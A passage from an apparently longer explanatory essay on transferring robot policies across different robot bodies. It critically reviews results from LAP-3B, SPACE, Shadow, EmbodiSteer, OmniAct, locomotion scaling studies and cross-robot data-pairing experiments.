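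On the three unseen set-ups, LAP-3B succeeded in over 50% of attempts on average, about twice the rate of the best policy the team trained for comparison. Five VLAs released by other groups all scored zero. The scores for single tasks are imprecise, since 10 successes in 20 attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 73%. But each policy's average covers 120 attempts, so chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of about 30 points.

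LAP-3B learned only by behaviour cloning. A fixed series of movements wouldn't find a tissue box and pull out a tissue, so the policy must have been using what it had learned. This refutes the literal version of the old argument, that only rewards transfer. However, as with any end-effector policy, each arm's controller worked out the joint angles.

### What the choice of words contributed

Zha and colleagues also trained three other policies to test whether the language descriptions were responsible. They used the same architecture and robot data as LAP-3B but differed in how the vision-language model learned about actions. The first, a replica of π0.5, learned to predict FAST tokens, which are codes that compress a chunk of motion. The second, a replica of π0, learned about actions only through the action expert. The third wrote the actions out as digits, but collapsed into predicting almost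 no movement.

This comparison is much better than the one with the released models because it holds the data and the network constant. LAP-3B beat the replicas of π0 and π0.5 by about 15 points on DROID, where the robot was familiar, and beat the better replica by about 30 points on the unseen robots. So perhaps half of the 30-point lead comes from LAP-3B being a better policy on any robot, and the rest from better transfer. That split is rough because the robots didn't all attempt the same tasks.

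The comparison also doesn't show that the words themselves were responsible. A language description gives only the total movement over a chunk, rounded to whole centimetres and degrees, while FAST tokens encode the movements within it. A coarse summary might be easier to learn and less tied to one robot, whatever symbols it uses. Digits are common in a language model's training text but don't describe a motion the way a phrase does, so the policy that wrote digits might have helped separate these explanations if it had worked.

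Zha and colleagues found some further evidence that describing motion helps. When they added an exercise in which the model describes the movement between two images, success rose on both the custom Franka and the YAM. They also measured each policy's error in predicting the actions in recordings from unseen robots, which was 0.151 for LAP-3B, 0.168 for the π0.5 replica and 0.189 for the π0 replica. A 10% reduction in error accompanied roughly a doubling of the success rate, which suggests that prediction error is a poor guide to how often a robot will finish a task.

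LAP also appeared to benefit more than the π0.5 replica from a larger vision-language model. Its prediction loss kept falling as the model grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, while the replica stopped improving and then got worse. But this test used held-out recordings from the training datasets, so it doesn't show that larger models transfer better to new robots.

### Why did the released models score zero?

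The zeros are weaker evidence than they look that ordinary copied policies fail on a new body. Four of the five released models also failed at nearly everything on the DROID set-up, so their zeros elsewhere can't show how much a change of body hurt their performance. The exception was π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID recordings. It did about as well as LAP-3B on the familiar DROID set-up but scored zero on all the others, even the one with the same kind of arm.

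That collapse is hard to attribute to cloning, or even to the older action formats, because the better replica succeeded in roughly a quarter of its attempts on the unseen robots. It had the same training data as LAP-3B and the same axes and normalization limits, which the team applied unchanged to every new arm. The released models had their own conventions, and Zha and colleagues don't report how they normalized those models' inputs and outputs for each new robot. A wrong choice could make every movement too short or too long. The team attributes the collapse to training that ties a policy to the "control conventions" of particular robots.

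Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, measured how much a policy's success rate can fall when two robots of the same model respond differently to the same commands. They trained a policy on 50 demonstrations of moving a box from the floor to a desk, all recorded on one Franka Research 3. It succeeded 98% of the time on that arm and 18% of the time on another Franka Research 3 with the same controller software. When they replayed a recorded series of commands, the gripper was 6.3 mm off its path on the original arm and 32.6 mm off on the other. They suspect that wear, manufacturing differences and details of the set-up such as cable tension cause the difference.

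A copied policy can fail on a new robot because an arm often moves less than its command specifies. Suppose one arm completes 80% of each commanded movement and another completes 50%. To move the first arm 2 cm, the demonstrator commands 2.5 cm. A policy that copies this command moves the second arm only 1.25 cm.

Lee and colleagues therefore train the policy to predict the motion that the gripper actually made, $\Delta p$, instead of the command. A small linear model then converts the prediction into a command $\hat u$ for the arm in use:

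$$\hat u = W\,\Delta p + b$$

In the example, it would turn 2 cm into a command of 4 cm. To fit $W$ and $b$, the new arm makes ten short random movements, which takes less than a minute. The software then keeps adjusting both values as the robot works by comparing each command with the movement it produced.

In one test, a policy was fine-tuned on 250 demonstrations from a UR5 arm and run on a Franka arm. The task was to sweep a cloth to the left side of the table. With an adapter, the policy succeeded in 92% of attempts. A policy that copied the UR5's commands stopped short and never succeeded. A policy that predicted the right motion but had no adapter also failed every time.

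This was one rather forgiving task. The policy also started from π0.5, whose predecessor already had a format for controlling a Franka, so the arm may have been new only to the last stage of training. Still, the result shows that a score of zero can come entirely from the conversion of motions into commands. The cause hardly matters to someone who just wants a released model to work, but it is very important to the argument about copying, since a policy may have learned the right motion and still fail because the arm doesn't carry it out.

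### How new were the new robots?

About 85% of LAP-3B's training examples came from DROID, which was recorded on Franka arms, so the custom Franka set-up used the arm most common in the training data. That set-up tested a change of gripper and camera, not a new arm.

Another 9% of the examples came from the Google Robot data used for RT-1 and the WidowX data in Bridge. Thirteen smaller datasets supplied the rest. One of these, Jaco Play, uses Kinova's Jaco arm. Zha and colleagues don't name the model of their own seven-joint Kinova, so it is hard to tell how similar it is to the Jaco. Jaco Play made up only 0.12% of the mixture, or two or three examples in each training batch of 2,048, and probably helped little. The YAM is the clearest case of an unfamiliar robot, because no dataset in the mixture is labelled as coming from a YAM and the robot had no wrist camera.

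Because so much of the training data came from DROID, it's also unclear how much pooling data from different robots contributed to the transfer. Zha and colleagues didn't report a version trained on DROID alone. If one had done nearly as well on the YAM, the variety of rooms, objects and camera positions in DROID might matter more than the data from other robots.

### Harder tasks still needed demonstrations

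The tasks LAP-3B succeeded at without new data were fairly simple. For two harder tasks, the researchers fine-tuned it on demonstrations from the target robot, so these were tests of (c). The YAM had to hang a roll of tape on a rack, and the custom Franka had to fold a towel and put it in a basket.

With 20 demonstrations on the YAM, LAP-3B reached about 50% task progress, and the replicas needed about 2.5 times as many to match it. A robot that grasped the tape every time but never carried it to the rack would also score 50%. The towel task gives more credit for putting an unfolded towel in the basket than for folding it properly and leaving it on the table. These scores show that LAP-3B needs less new data than the replicas, but not that 20 demonstrations are enough to make a robot reliable.

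For the tape task, the team switched the YAM from gripper commands to joint commands for more precise control, so the network also had to learn to control that arm's joints from the demonstrations. The earlier training seems to have helped even though it used a different kind of output. Octo's earlier training also helped when users attached a new output head.

All of these robots had one arm. Zha and colleagues suggest that the descriptions could cover two arms by stating a motion for each, but they haven't tested this. They also haven't tested tasks that need very fast reactions or extreme precision.

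### Narrower tests with more help from engineers

Other projects have moved copied policies to new arms by removing one difference between the robots at a time. One such difference is how the arm looks on camera. In *SHADOW*, Lepert, Doshi and Bohg (2025) trained policies in simulation on a Franka Panda with a Robotiq gripper and ran them on three other kinds of arm. Each arm's controller could move the gripper where the policy specified, but success rates were still close to zero, apparently because the images contained an unfamiliar robot.

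Shadow edits images so that the training robot, a Panda, and the target robot look alike. During training, software blacks out the Panda in every image and adds a black silhouette of the target arm, with its gripper in the same position. At run time, it blacks out the target arm and adds a silhouette of the Panda. The images in both cases show the combined outline of the two robots. In a block-stacking test, the policy succeeded 97% of the time on both a UR5e and an IIWA arm. When the researchers blacked out only the robot that was present, the success rates were 2% and 0%, respectively.

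In five of the six simulated tasks, Shadow did about as well on the new arms as an ordinary policy did on the Panda. The exception was putting a mug in a drawer. One of the target grippers was wide enough to jam against the side of the drawer, and no change to the images could fix that. On a real UR5e, Shadow matched the original robot's performance on two of four tasks. On the others, it sometimes narrowly missed a grasp and couldn't recover.

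In *EmbodiSteer*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained policies on simulated demonstrations by a floating gripper with a wrist camera and no arm. When they attached the same gripper and camera to nine different arms, the policies succeeded in 90% of attempts at placing toast, turning on a tap and making coffee. The rest of the arm therefore made little difference in clear surroundings. RDT2, which learned from recordings made with handheld grippers, also relies on a matching gripper and wrist camera.

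The rest of the arm matters more around obstacles, because a policy that has learned only from a floating gripper has no information about where the robot's elbow will go. When Wang and colleagues added obstacles, the success rate of the same policies fell to 35.7%, and the robots collided with something in 57.6% of attempts.

EmbodiSteer corrects for this while the policy generates its motion by diffusion. After each denoising step, it converts the gripper's planned path into joint angles for the particular arm. If any part of the arm would come too close to an obstacle, EmbodiSteer shifts the joints to restore a safe distance while changing the gripper's path as little as possible. This raised the success rate to 64.2% and cut collisions to 11.5%. On two real arms, a UR5 and a Panda, successes among obstacles rose from 25 to 47 out of 60, and attempts with a collision fell from 58 to 4.

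This result gives some support to the intuition behind rewards. The copied gripper path carried over to every arm, but the posture of the rest of the arm had to change with the body. EmbodiSteer worked out this posture from an explicit objective to avoid obstacles and keep the gripper near its path. Engineers wrote the objective by hand, so the experiment doesn't test whether a robot could have learned it from demonstrations.

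Another approach is to add more robot bodies to the training data without recording anything new. In *OXE-AugE*, Ji, Polavaram and colleagues observe that four types of robot account for over 85% of the real data in the Open X-Embodiment collection. They used software to add versions of the recordings with nine different robots, which more than tripled the size of the collection. After fine-tuning two existing policies, OpenVLA and π0, on the expanded collection, they report that success rates on unseen combinations of robot and gripper improved by 24–45% across four real tasks. This is a weaker test than using an unfamiliar arm, because a combination can be new even when the training data contains the arm and the gripper separately.

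These projects differ both in how much of the body changed and in what the engineers had to provide:

| Method | What was new about the body | What engineers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| LAP-3B | The gripper and camera, or the arm | Shared axes and normalization limits |
| SPACE | A Franka in place of a UR5 | Calibration movements on the new arm |
| Shadow | The arm, the gripper, or both | Models of both robots, a calibrated camera, and a new policy for each target |
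| RDT2 | The arm | A gripper and wrist camera that match the data |
| EmbodiSteer | The arm | The arm's geometry and the positions of obstacles |
| OXE-AugE | The combination of arm and gripper | Recordings altered to include nine other robots |

LAP-3B needed the least information about each new robot and had the lowest success rates of the policies that worked. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the pattern makes sense because each piece of information removes a way for the policy to fail.

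In nearly all of these tests, the demonstrated gripper path was still a good one for the new robot. Lepert and colleagues explicitly consider only tasks that both robots can complete "using similar strategies". The results are therefore compatible with the narrower claim that a copied policy transfers only when the right behaviour is the same for both robots.

### Dream-1 and its maker's claims

In October 2026, the start-up Dream Labs released a model called Dream-1. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) claims that Dream-1 can control many two-armed robots with simple grippers, without data from those robots, and do tasks it was never shown. This would go well beyond LAP-3B, which was tested only on single arms. The company shows video clips of 27 unseen robots in simulation and of real ones, including the PR2, a research robot released 18 years earlier. But the company selected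 the simulated runs, up to five for each robot, so they show that Dream-1 can succeed on these robots but not how often it does.

Dream-1 had an average task score of 59% in an evaluation published by Dream Labs, according to 吕 (2026), in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. 吕 cautions that this isn't the same as a success rate in a real home or factory. Dream-1 outputs gripper positions and doesn't plan a path for the whole arm, so it can fail near obstacles or joint limits, much as the uncorrected policies did in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

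Partners and beta testers have also run Dream-1 at their own sites. One of them, Robocurve, is a public benefit corporation that evaluates AI models and robots on real-world tasks, according to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*. The Dream-1 developer's page includes clips from these sites but no success rates measured by the partners, and there seems to be no published outside test of Dream-1 on unseen robots.

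## What happens when the new body calls for different behaviour?

A long arm can grasp a distant cube from above, but a shorter arm may only be able to reach it by stretching out and approaching from the side. If all the demonstrations show the grasp from above, copying the gripper's path won't work for the shorter arm, and its controller can't fix this because no joint angles produce that path.

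### Why the policy needs information about the body

Suppose two robots face the same scene, and a policy receives exactly the same input from both. It then assigns the same probabilities to the possible motions on each robot. Let $A_1$ be the set of motions that work on one robot and $A_2$ the set that work on the other. If no motion works on both,

$$\pi(A_1 \mid o,\ell) + \pi(A_2 \mid o,\ell) \le 1$$

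A policy that succeeds 90% of the time on one robot can therefore succeed at most 10% of the time on the other, however much data it trains on.

Real policies can usually infer something about the body from the images and joint readings. The limit also applies only when the robot can't try again. If it can, a failed motion in its recent history gives the policy a clue about the body. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) uses such clues for walking robots. A separate module estimates the robot's physical parameters from recent observations and passes them to the policy, which helps when the body's description is unknown or changing.

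Another response is to ignore demonstrations that the new robot can't follow. Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, train a score for how feasible each demonstration is, so that the robot learns mainly from the ones it could carry out. This filters out bad examples but doesn't supply better ones.

Gupta, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *UMI-on-Air*, keep a policy that knows nothing about the body and let the robot's controller correct it. They trained the policy on recordings of people using a handheld gripper, then ran it on a drone with an arm. As in EmbodiSteer, the correction takes place while the policy generates its gripper path $a$ by diffusion. At each step, the controller calculates how badly the drone would follow the path, and software shifts the path to lower that cost:

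$$\tilde a = a - \lambda\,\omega\,\nabla_a L_{\text{track}}(a)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\omega$ keeps it weak while the path is still mostly noise. In simulation, the correction raised the drone's success rate by over 9% on average, and by over 20% when the researchers added disturbances. From the same observation, it bent the paths of a UR10e arm upwards and those of the drone downwards. But this method favours the more feasible of the motions the policy already generates. When Gupta and colleagues made the correction too strong, the motions became overcautious and unlike the training data.

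A more direct solution is to give the policy a description of the body, $b$, as an input, so that it becomes $\pi(A \mid o, \ell, b)$. The network can then learn from demonstrations on many bodies how the right action changes with $b$, and interpolate for bodies in between those in the training data.

For a two-joint arm whose links both have length $l$, the elbow angle that puts the hand at distance $d$ from the shoulder satisfies $\cos\theta_2 = d^2/(2l^2) - 1$. Suppose a network has learned the right angles for reaching a block 0.447 m away with links of 25 cm and 35 cm, and interpolates linearly between them. It will bend an arm with 30 cm links by 77 degrees instead of 84, which puts the hand 2.3 cm too far out. With examples at 28 cm and 32 cm, the error shrinks to about 3 mm. An arm with 20 cm links can't reach the block at all, but extending the line from the 25 cm and 35 cm examples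 still gives an angle of 29 degrees. More training bodies make interpolation more accurate, but interpolating between elbow angles doesn't produce a new behaviour, such as picking up a stick to reach the block.

### A thousand walking robots

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), by researchers in the United States and Germany, tests whether training a policy on more bodies helps it control bodies it wasn't trained on. Their software generated 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 quadrupeds and 332 hexapods. The robots differed in the size of their parts, the number of knees in each leg (from none to three) and how far the knees could bend. The researchers set aside a random 20% of the robots for testing.

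They then trained a separate expert for each robot by reinforcement learning. The reward gave points for following a commanded speed and direction and subtracted points for tilting, jerky movements, collisions between body parts and other faults. Training all the experts took about five days on 160 graphics cards.

Finally, they recorded the experts and trained one policy to copy them all by minimizing the squared difference between its actions and theirs. The policy's input describes each joint's position, axis, limits and motor strength, along with the robot's mass and dimensions, so it can learn a different response for each body. If it couldn't tell the robots apart, it would average their gaits.

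Performance on the held-out robots improved with more training robots. Within a single class, using all the training robots instead of 5% of them could double the total reward. The gains levelled off at around 100 robots for quadrupeds and hexapods but continued for humanoids, which are harder to keep upright. When the researchers pooled all three classes, the average reward on the mixed test set rose from 18 to nearly 30. These scores show a trend, but they aren't success rates, and their scale differs between classes.

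More bodies also meant more recordings, so the researchers tested the effect of data separately. They kept only 5% of the training robots, about 40 bodies, and added more recordings of each. Quadrupling the data produced nearly all the improvement that extra recordings could bring, and the score then levelled off well below what the full set of robots achieved. This control, which the Open X-Embodiment experiments lacked, shows that the variety of bodies mattered, at least for walking on flat ground in simulation.

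The policy also controlled two real robots without further training, using only a standard file that describes each robot's parts. The Unitree Go2, a quadruped, walked steadily on grass, cobblestones and gravel. The Unitree H1, a humanoid, walked on a flat laboratory floor, though the transfer worked less well than on the Go2. Neither robot was in the training set, but both were close to robots that were, because the researchers had partly based their generated robots on these two. In the generated humanoid most like the H1, each joint was within a few centimetres of its position on the H1, and the height differed by about 10 cm.

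In a more revealing test, the researchers used software to restrict the Go2's right rear knee to 20% of its normal range. The robot held that leg further back and walked with a stable limp. The simulated ant's copied policy, trained on only one body, had failed completely when two legs stopped working. But a stiff knee is a milder change, and experts had already found gaits for generated robots with knees restricted to 20% of their range. The researchers list one scaling factor for a robot's knees, which suggests that all of its knees were equally stiff. If so, walking with only one stiff knee was new to the policy, though it had trained on robots whose knees were all stiff.

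### The reward found the gaits, and copying spread them

A policy trained by copying walked on bodies that weren't in its training data, and it adjusted its joint commands to suit them. This is further evidence against the literal claim that only rewards transfer. But the gaits it copied came from reinforcement learning, which found them by trial and error on each training robot, using essentially the same reward for hundreds of different bodies. The old argument predicts that a good reward should make this possible.

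The researchers wrote this reward by hand, so the study doesn't show that a reward inferred from demonstrations would have worked. The reward also specifies more than the outcome, since it penalizes asymmetry and departures from a standard standing pose. The researchers changed four of its coefficients to improve the humanoids' walking style.

Here, reward training produced a set of solutions, and copying then extended them to new bodies. A new expert has to practise on its own robot, while the copied policy can try to control a held-out robot as soon as it has that robot's description. The copied policy learned only from recordings of reward-trained policies, which were one source among many for π0.7.

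Patel and Song (2024), in *GET-Zero*, used the same two stages for a robot hand turning a cube. They needed joint-level control because hands that have different numbers of fingers, and can touch the cube anywhere along them, have no natural equivalent of a single gripper command. They designed 236 versions of a four-fingered hand by removing joints. For 44 of these, reinforcement learning produced experts that could turn the cube all the way round within 30 seconds, and they trained one policy to copy those experts.

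The copied policy could control hands with joint arrangements it hadn't seen in training. It could also control hands with links 1.5 cm longer, a small step beyond training, where link length hadn't varied. Patel and Song report a 20% improvement over earlier designs. They also trained the network to predict the position of every joint, to help it learn the hand's geometry.

They point out that the demonstrations could equally have come from people or from an optimization method, since cloning needs only the recorded actions.

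### How OmniAct's demonstrations were made

Fan and colleagues used a planner rather than reinforcement learning. Their software generated random robot arms, then discarded 84.4% of them because they collided with themselves and 97.5% of the rest because they failed a grasping test.

The planner worked in MolmoSpaces, a simulator with over 230,000 indoor environments and 42 million grasps marked on objects (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026). It moved each arm towards a series of target poses and, at every step, chose a motion the arm could make. It had no long-term strategy for any particular body. Fan and colleagues rotated the target grasps at random and accepted any angle the arm could reach, so the recordings include grasps from above, from the side and in between.

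The researchers kept only the successful episodes, a little over a third. This left 1,029,605 recordings from 800,196 arms, fewer than the million arms they advertise. Each arm contributed about 1.3 recordings on average, so the network had little chance to learn a separate routine for each arm and had to learn patterns shared by many.

These motions weren't trained with a reward, but the filter acted like a very simple one, giving 1 for finishing the task and 0 for failing. As in the walking study, a system with a goal and access to each body worked out the motions before the network copied them. The planner needed target poses and an accurate model of each arm, but no practice. OmniAct therefore shows that copying across bodies doesn't require reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that copying works without a source of motions suited to the training bodies.

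### Results on unseen arms

The main test covered 2,000 simulated episodes in which both the arm and the scene were absent from training. OmniAct succeeded in 63.0% of them:

| Policy | Picking up | Closing | All six kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | 70.4% | 71.8% | 63.0% |
| UMI with the same data and cameras, but no joint graph | 65.4% | 68.9% | 57.9% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned on DROID | 1.9% | 69.2% | 17.8% |

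Much of OmniAct's 45-point lead over π0.5 also appears on π0.5's own robot, so the new body probably doesn't explain all of it. On a simulated Franka, the kind of arm in the DROID data, π0.5 succeeded in only about 30% of episodes in similar scenes, while OmniAct reached 69.1% without having trained on a Franka. A likely reason is that OmniAct trained in the same simulator.

Changing the body lowered π0.5's success rate at picking things up from 29.5% on the Franka to 1.9% on the unseen arms. But π0.5 was almost as good as OmniAct at closing things. A push from any of several directions will often close a door or drawer, while a grasp has to suit the gripper and the arm's reach. This fits the idea that copying without a description of the body works best when the same behaviour suits many bodies.

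UMI is the better comparison for the joint graph. It scored only 5.1 points lower, but its external cameras also showed the arm. A version with only wrist images and no graph scored 21.1%. That drop doesn't isolate the value of seeing the body, because removing the external cameras also removes their view of the objects and the room.

In simulation, training on more arms mattered more than the graph. OmniAct's success rate fell by 6.5 points when it was trained on half of the arms, and by 26.8 points when it was trained on an eighth. But Fan and colleagues reduced the number of recordings along with the number of arms, so this test, unlike the walking study, doesn't separate the effect of more varied bodies from the effect of more data.

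Adding the drone method's correction to a version of UMI with only wrist images raised its score only from 21.1% to 21.4%. Adjusting paths to suit the controller evidently couldn't make up for what this policy was missing.

A different approach is to work out what to do during the episode. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, controlled the same kinds of arm on three of the tasks and chose new actions every five steps. It succeeded in 41.1% of episodes, compared with 64.7% for OmniAct. With twice as many steps, it reached 54.8%. Each of its scores has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the last gap could be chance. Fan and colleagues observed that it kept retrying with different solutions. Retrying in this way can find motions that suit a body without demonstrations from similar bodies.

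On real robots, OmniAct moved objects successfully in 14 of 20 trials on a Franka and 13 of 20 on the OpenYAM, which had a gripper absent from every tested policy's training data. On the OpenYAM, MolmoAct2, whose training included YAM arms, succeeded 7 times, while LAP-3B and UMI never did. Fan and colleagues describe OmniAct's result as nearly twice as good as MolmoAct2's, but with 20 trials each, the difference could well be chance. The gap between OmniAct and UMI is too large to be explained by chance.

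The OpenYAM is at the edge of the training range. Only 1.2% of the generated arms have a shorter reach, and only 3.3% have less stiff joints. Fan and colleagues conclude that training on many bodies is enough for typical arms, and that the graph helps with arms near the edge. However, the OpenYAM is their only real example of one near the edge.

### Do the arms use different strategies?

A policy can succeed on many arms without treating them differently if one gripper path suits them all. Fan and colleagues compared the OpenYAM with the Lite6, a real arm with a shorter reach. Both arms grasped a nearby object from above. When the object was at the edge of the Lite6's reach, the Lite6 came in from the side with its gripper about 20 degrees from the table, while the OpenYAM still grasped from above.

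A controller following a shared path couldn't have produced this difference, because the gripper's path differs between the arms, not just the joint angles. The policy apparently learned which approach suits which arm. This is evidence against the narrower claim that a copied policy transfers only when the right behaviour is the same on both bodies.

The OpenYAM also used its long final link. When the object was close to its destination, the robot sometimes rotated the gripper to swing the object across, without the usual lift and drop. To reach distant targets, it sometimes extended the link horizontally before rotating the gripper, which Fan and colleagues didn't see MolmoAct2 do. They suggest that the swing is a side effect of the varied gripper angles in their training data.

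These examples show what the policy can do but not how often it does it, because Fan and colleagues give no counts for the different approaches. Side grasps were also common enough in the recordings that the policy didn't have to generate a new kind of grasp for the Lite6. It still did more than copy a fixed path, since it had to select a demonstrated approach for an arm on which that approach hadn't been demonstrated.

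### Bodies outside the training range

Most tests of policies that take the body as an input stay within the range of the training bodies. *CEI* (2026) describes earlier policies of this kind as generalizing to new bodies "within the training distribution". In the walking study, the generator chose from lists of values, such as thigh lengths of 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 or 1.6 times the standard. The held-out robots were mostly new combinations of values that appeared in training.

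Policies do worse on a new robot when the training set has few robots similar to it. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025) tested a shared policy for getting humanoids up after a fall, leaving a different one of seven robots out of training each time. The policy succeeded 72% of the time on one unseen robot but 17% to 42% on the other six. The researchers recommend including unusual bodies in training. *H-Zero* (2025) also found that humanoid policies did better on unseen robots when the training set was broader, especially when it included robots with very different shapes.

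Generating more bodies helps only if the generator covers the right features. *LocoFormer* (2025), which trained a walking policy on generated robots, notes that real robots often break the generator's design assumptions. For example, the G1 humanoid has joints whose axes are offset forwards or backwards, which the generator never produced. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) argues more broadly that methods based on simple variations of the body usually assume similar dynamics and therefore suit narrower families of robots.

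Fan and colleagues also drew the episodes in OmniAct's main benchmark from the planner's successful recordings, so every test pairs an arm with a task that the planner had already solved on that arm. If an arm needed a cleverer strategy than the planner could find, that pairing would have no recording and would be missing from the test. The 63.0% therefore measures how well copying extends the planner's solutions, not whether it can go beyond them.

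None of these experiments shows a copied policy using an ability that no demonstrator had. A test could remove every side grasp from OmniAct's training data, then have the Lite6 try to pick up an object it can reach only from the side. If it succeeded, copying would have produced a strategy that suited the new body but appeared in no demonstration.

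## When does data from other robots help, and what is carried over?

The walking robots and OmniAct's arms learned from motions that software generated to suit each training body. Laboratories that work with real recordings rarely have this option. They have demonstrations from whichever robots people happened to own, and must decide which to add to their own data. The RT-X results give little guidance, because the same pool of data helped RT-1-X in small laboratories and hurt it in large ones. Several later studies deliberately varied the data, and give a better idea of when other robots' recordings help and what a policy learns from them.

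### Matched demonstrations or more variety

*Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* compares two ways of choosing recordings from other robots. One is to make them as varied as possible. The other is to collect pairs in which two robots do the same thing. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations from a target robot, mixed half and half with recordings from other robots, and kept the network and the training procedure fixed.

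The study looked separately at differences in camera viewpoint, appearance (textures, lighting and background) and morphology (the gripper's shape and the arm's joints). Unpaired recordings shared only the kind of task. Task-paired recordings showed two robots handling the same objects, from the same starting positions, towards the same goal. In trajectory-paired recordings, the two robots also moved in the same way. To find such pairs in simulation, software compared the paths of the grippers and objects using dynamic time warping, which lines up two motions even when one is faster than the other.

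These are the success rates in simulated kitchens when the added recordings were varied:

| What differed between the robots | No added data | Unpaired | Task-paired | Trajectory-paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 35% | 64% | 68% | 70% |
| Appearance | 35% | 54% | 62% | 68% |
| Morphology | 24% | 28% | 48% | 64% |

When the researchers spent the same extra budget on the target robot, it reached 75%. The Open X-Embodiment tests did not include this comparison.

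For viewpoint and appearance, variety alone produced most of the gain. For morphology, it raised the score by only 4 points, which could be chance. Going from two kinds of robot to ten helped little, raising the score from 24% to 28% without pairs and from 62% to 64% with them.

The scores don't support the paper's further conclusion that morphology benefits most from "targeted" recordings, which are chosen to resemble the target robot. The level of pairing affected the scores, but at every level targeted recordings scored only 2 to 4 points lower than varied ones, which is too little to favour either.

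A likely reason is that unpaired recordings don't show which differences come from the body. If one arm always clears the sink and another always turns on the tap, their movements could differ because of the robot, the task or both. When both arms clear the same sink, the task stays the same and only the robot differs.

The software selected trajectory pairs in which the two grippers already moved alike, so the 64% applies only to tasks that both bodies can do in the same way. The result doesn't show that pairing would help a short arm learn to approach from the side when a longer arm had always reached from above.

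On real robots, the researchers compared a policy fine-tuned with Open X-Embodiment data to one also trained on paired recordings. Across two tasks and three pairs of robots, the second policy scored 20 to 25 points higher. The new data, rather than the pairing, could explain this gain, because the researchers didn't test a policy trained on the same amount of new, unpaired recordings. The simulated results are therefore better evidence that pairing itself helps.

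In another test, policies trained only on the WidowX recordings in Bridge never succeeded on the other robots. With paired recordings added, they put a strawberry in a pot in up to 75% of trials and stacked one block on another in up to 65%. A modest number of pairs apparently made the Bridge recordings usable on other robots.

Pairing seems to matter for human demonstrations too. *BATCH* (2026) trains a policy on human and robot recordings matched by behaviour, and tests it on two real tasks. In one comparison, its developers replaced the matched recordings with randomly chosen ones. They conclude that matching and their method of training on the matched pairs each help, but warn that bad matches could teach the policy the wrong correspondence.

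### Other robots compared with captions and human video

Lin, Arora and colleagues, most of them at Toyota Research Institute, compared data from other robots with several other kinds of extra training data in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*. They trained 89 policies and tested them in about 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones. The baseline policy learned from 523 hours of the team's own recordings, covering 403 tasks. In separate experiments, the researchers added 1,150 hours of recordings from 12 robot set-ups in Open X-Embodiment, general image-and-text data, written descriptions of the robot's motions, human videos, and actions converted into discrete tokens.

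Data from other robots improved the policy's performance under changed lighting, textures and camera settings, on tasks absent from its training data, and on instructions about unfamiliar objects. It made no statistically significant difference on tasks the policy had already been trained on, under normal conditions. Similarly, RT-2-X did no better on the Google Robot's own tasks than a policy trained on that robot alone.

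The extra data helped most when the team trained the network on data from the other robots first and then only on data from the target robot. Lin and colleagues suggest that the first phase teaches general visual and behavioural patterns, while the second lets the network specialize.

The most useful additions were image-and-text data and captions that a vision-language model wrote for robot recordings and human videos. The captioned human videos contained no robot commands, yet they improved performance in the same areas as the other robots' recordings. So a policy can improve in these areas without copying another robot's motor commands, and the gains from other robots' data may come largely from the new scenes, objects and wording.

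That can't be the whole explanation for every test. Some of the unseen tasks required the robot to combine familiar skills in new ways, and other robots' demonstrations might have shown it how. But the unseen tasks used familiar objects and surroundings, and the experiment didn't include a version that kept the other robots' images and captions but removed their actions, which would show how much the actions contributed.

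Lin and colleagues' results on discrete tokens are relevant to LAP-3B, which did better than a replica of π0.5 trained on FAST tokens. They found that FAST tokens did not help overall and made the policy worse at unseen tasks. They suspect that these near-exact codes push the network towards precise motions at the expense of more general features. Short scripted descriptions of the gripper's motion, similar to those LAP-3B learns from, helped, but the richer captions helped more.

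Latent actions learned from video helped only when the target robot had little data. The advantage disappeared once the researchers gave the comparison policy plenty of robot data and training time. They suspect that part of the earlier benefit came from extra computation rather than from the videos.

### An earlier test with driving data

Yang, Glossop and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation*, extended pooling to robots without arms. They trained one policy on 18 datasets of arms, wheeled and legged robots, and cars, and specified each task with a picture of the intended result. They also aligned the action axes so that moving left, for example, changed the view from a wrist camera much as it changed the view from a wheeled robot's camera.

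Adding the navigation and driving data raised the success rate of a WidowX arm by 20% on average across five tasks. Adding data from arms improved navigation by 5–7%, but Yang and colleagues say this gain could be due to variation between test runs.

A wheeled robot can't demonstrate a grasp, so it must have contributed something else. The researchers tested one possibility by removing the goal picture from a task in which the arm grasps unfamiliar objects in a cluttered scene:

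| What the policy received | Arm data only | With navigation data |
|---|---|---|
| A goal picture, and it had to grasp the right object | 20% | 55% |
| No goal picture, and any object counted | 40% | 45% |

The two rows measure different things, but they suggest that the navigation data mainly helped the arm identify and locate the object it had to approach, and did little for grasping itself. Indoor navigation data helped, but recordings from forest trails and off-road driving didn't. Yang and colleagues suggest that indoor scenes are more useful because they contain sharp angles and objects with clear edges.

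With navigation data, the network's internal vectors also predicted the time left to the goal slightly better. But this prediction improved by about the same amount on the unfamiliar objects, where the success rate nearly tripled, and on a shelf task, where the success rate rose by only 14%. Better prediction therefore doesn't explain the gains very well.

Finally, the researchers put the policy on Mobile ALOHA, which has a wheeled base and two ViperX arms. In 50% of trials, the robot drove to a table, picked up an egg with one arm and put it on a plate. The researchers call this robot a new embodiment. Its combination of arm and base was new, but their training data included demonstrations from a ViperX arm.

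### When pooling does harm

The clearest case of harm is the collapse of two humanoids in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*. The method learns from a fixed set of recordings in which every step has a reward score for how well the robot is walking, so it isn't a direct test of cloning.

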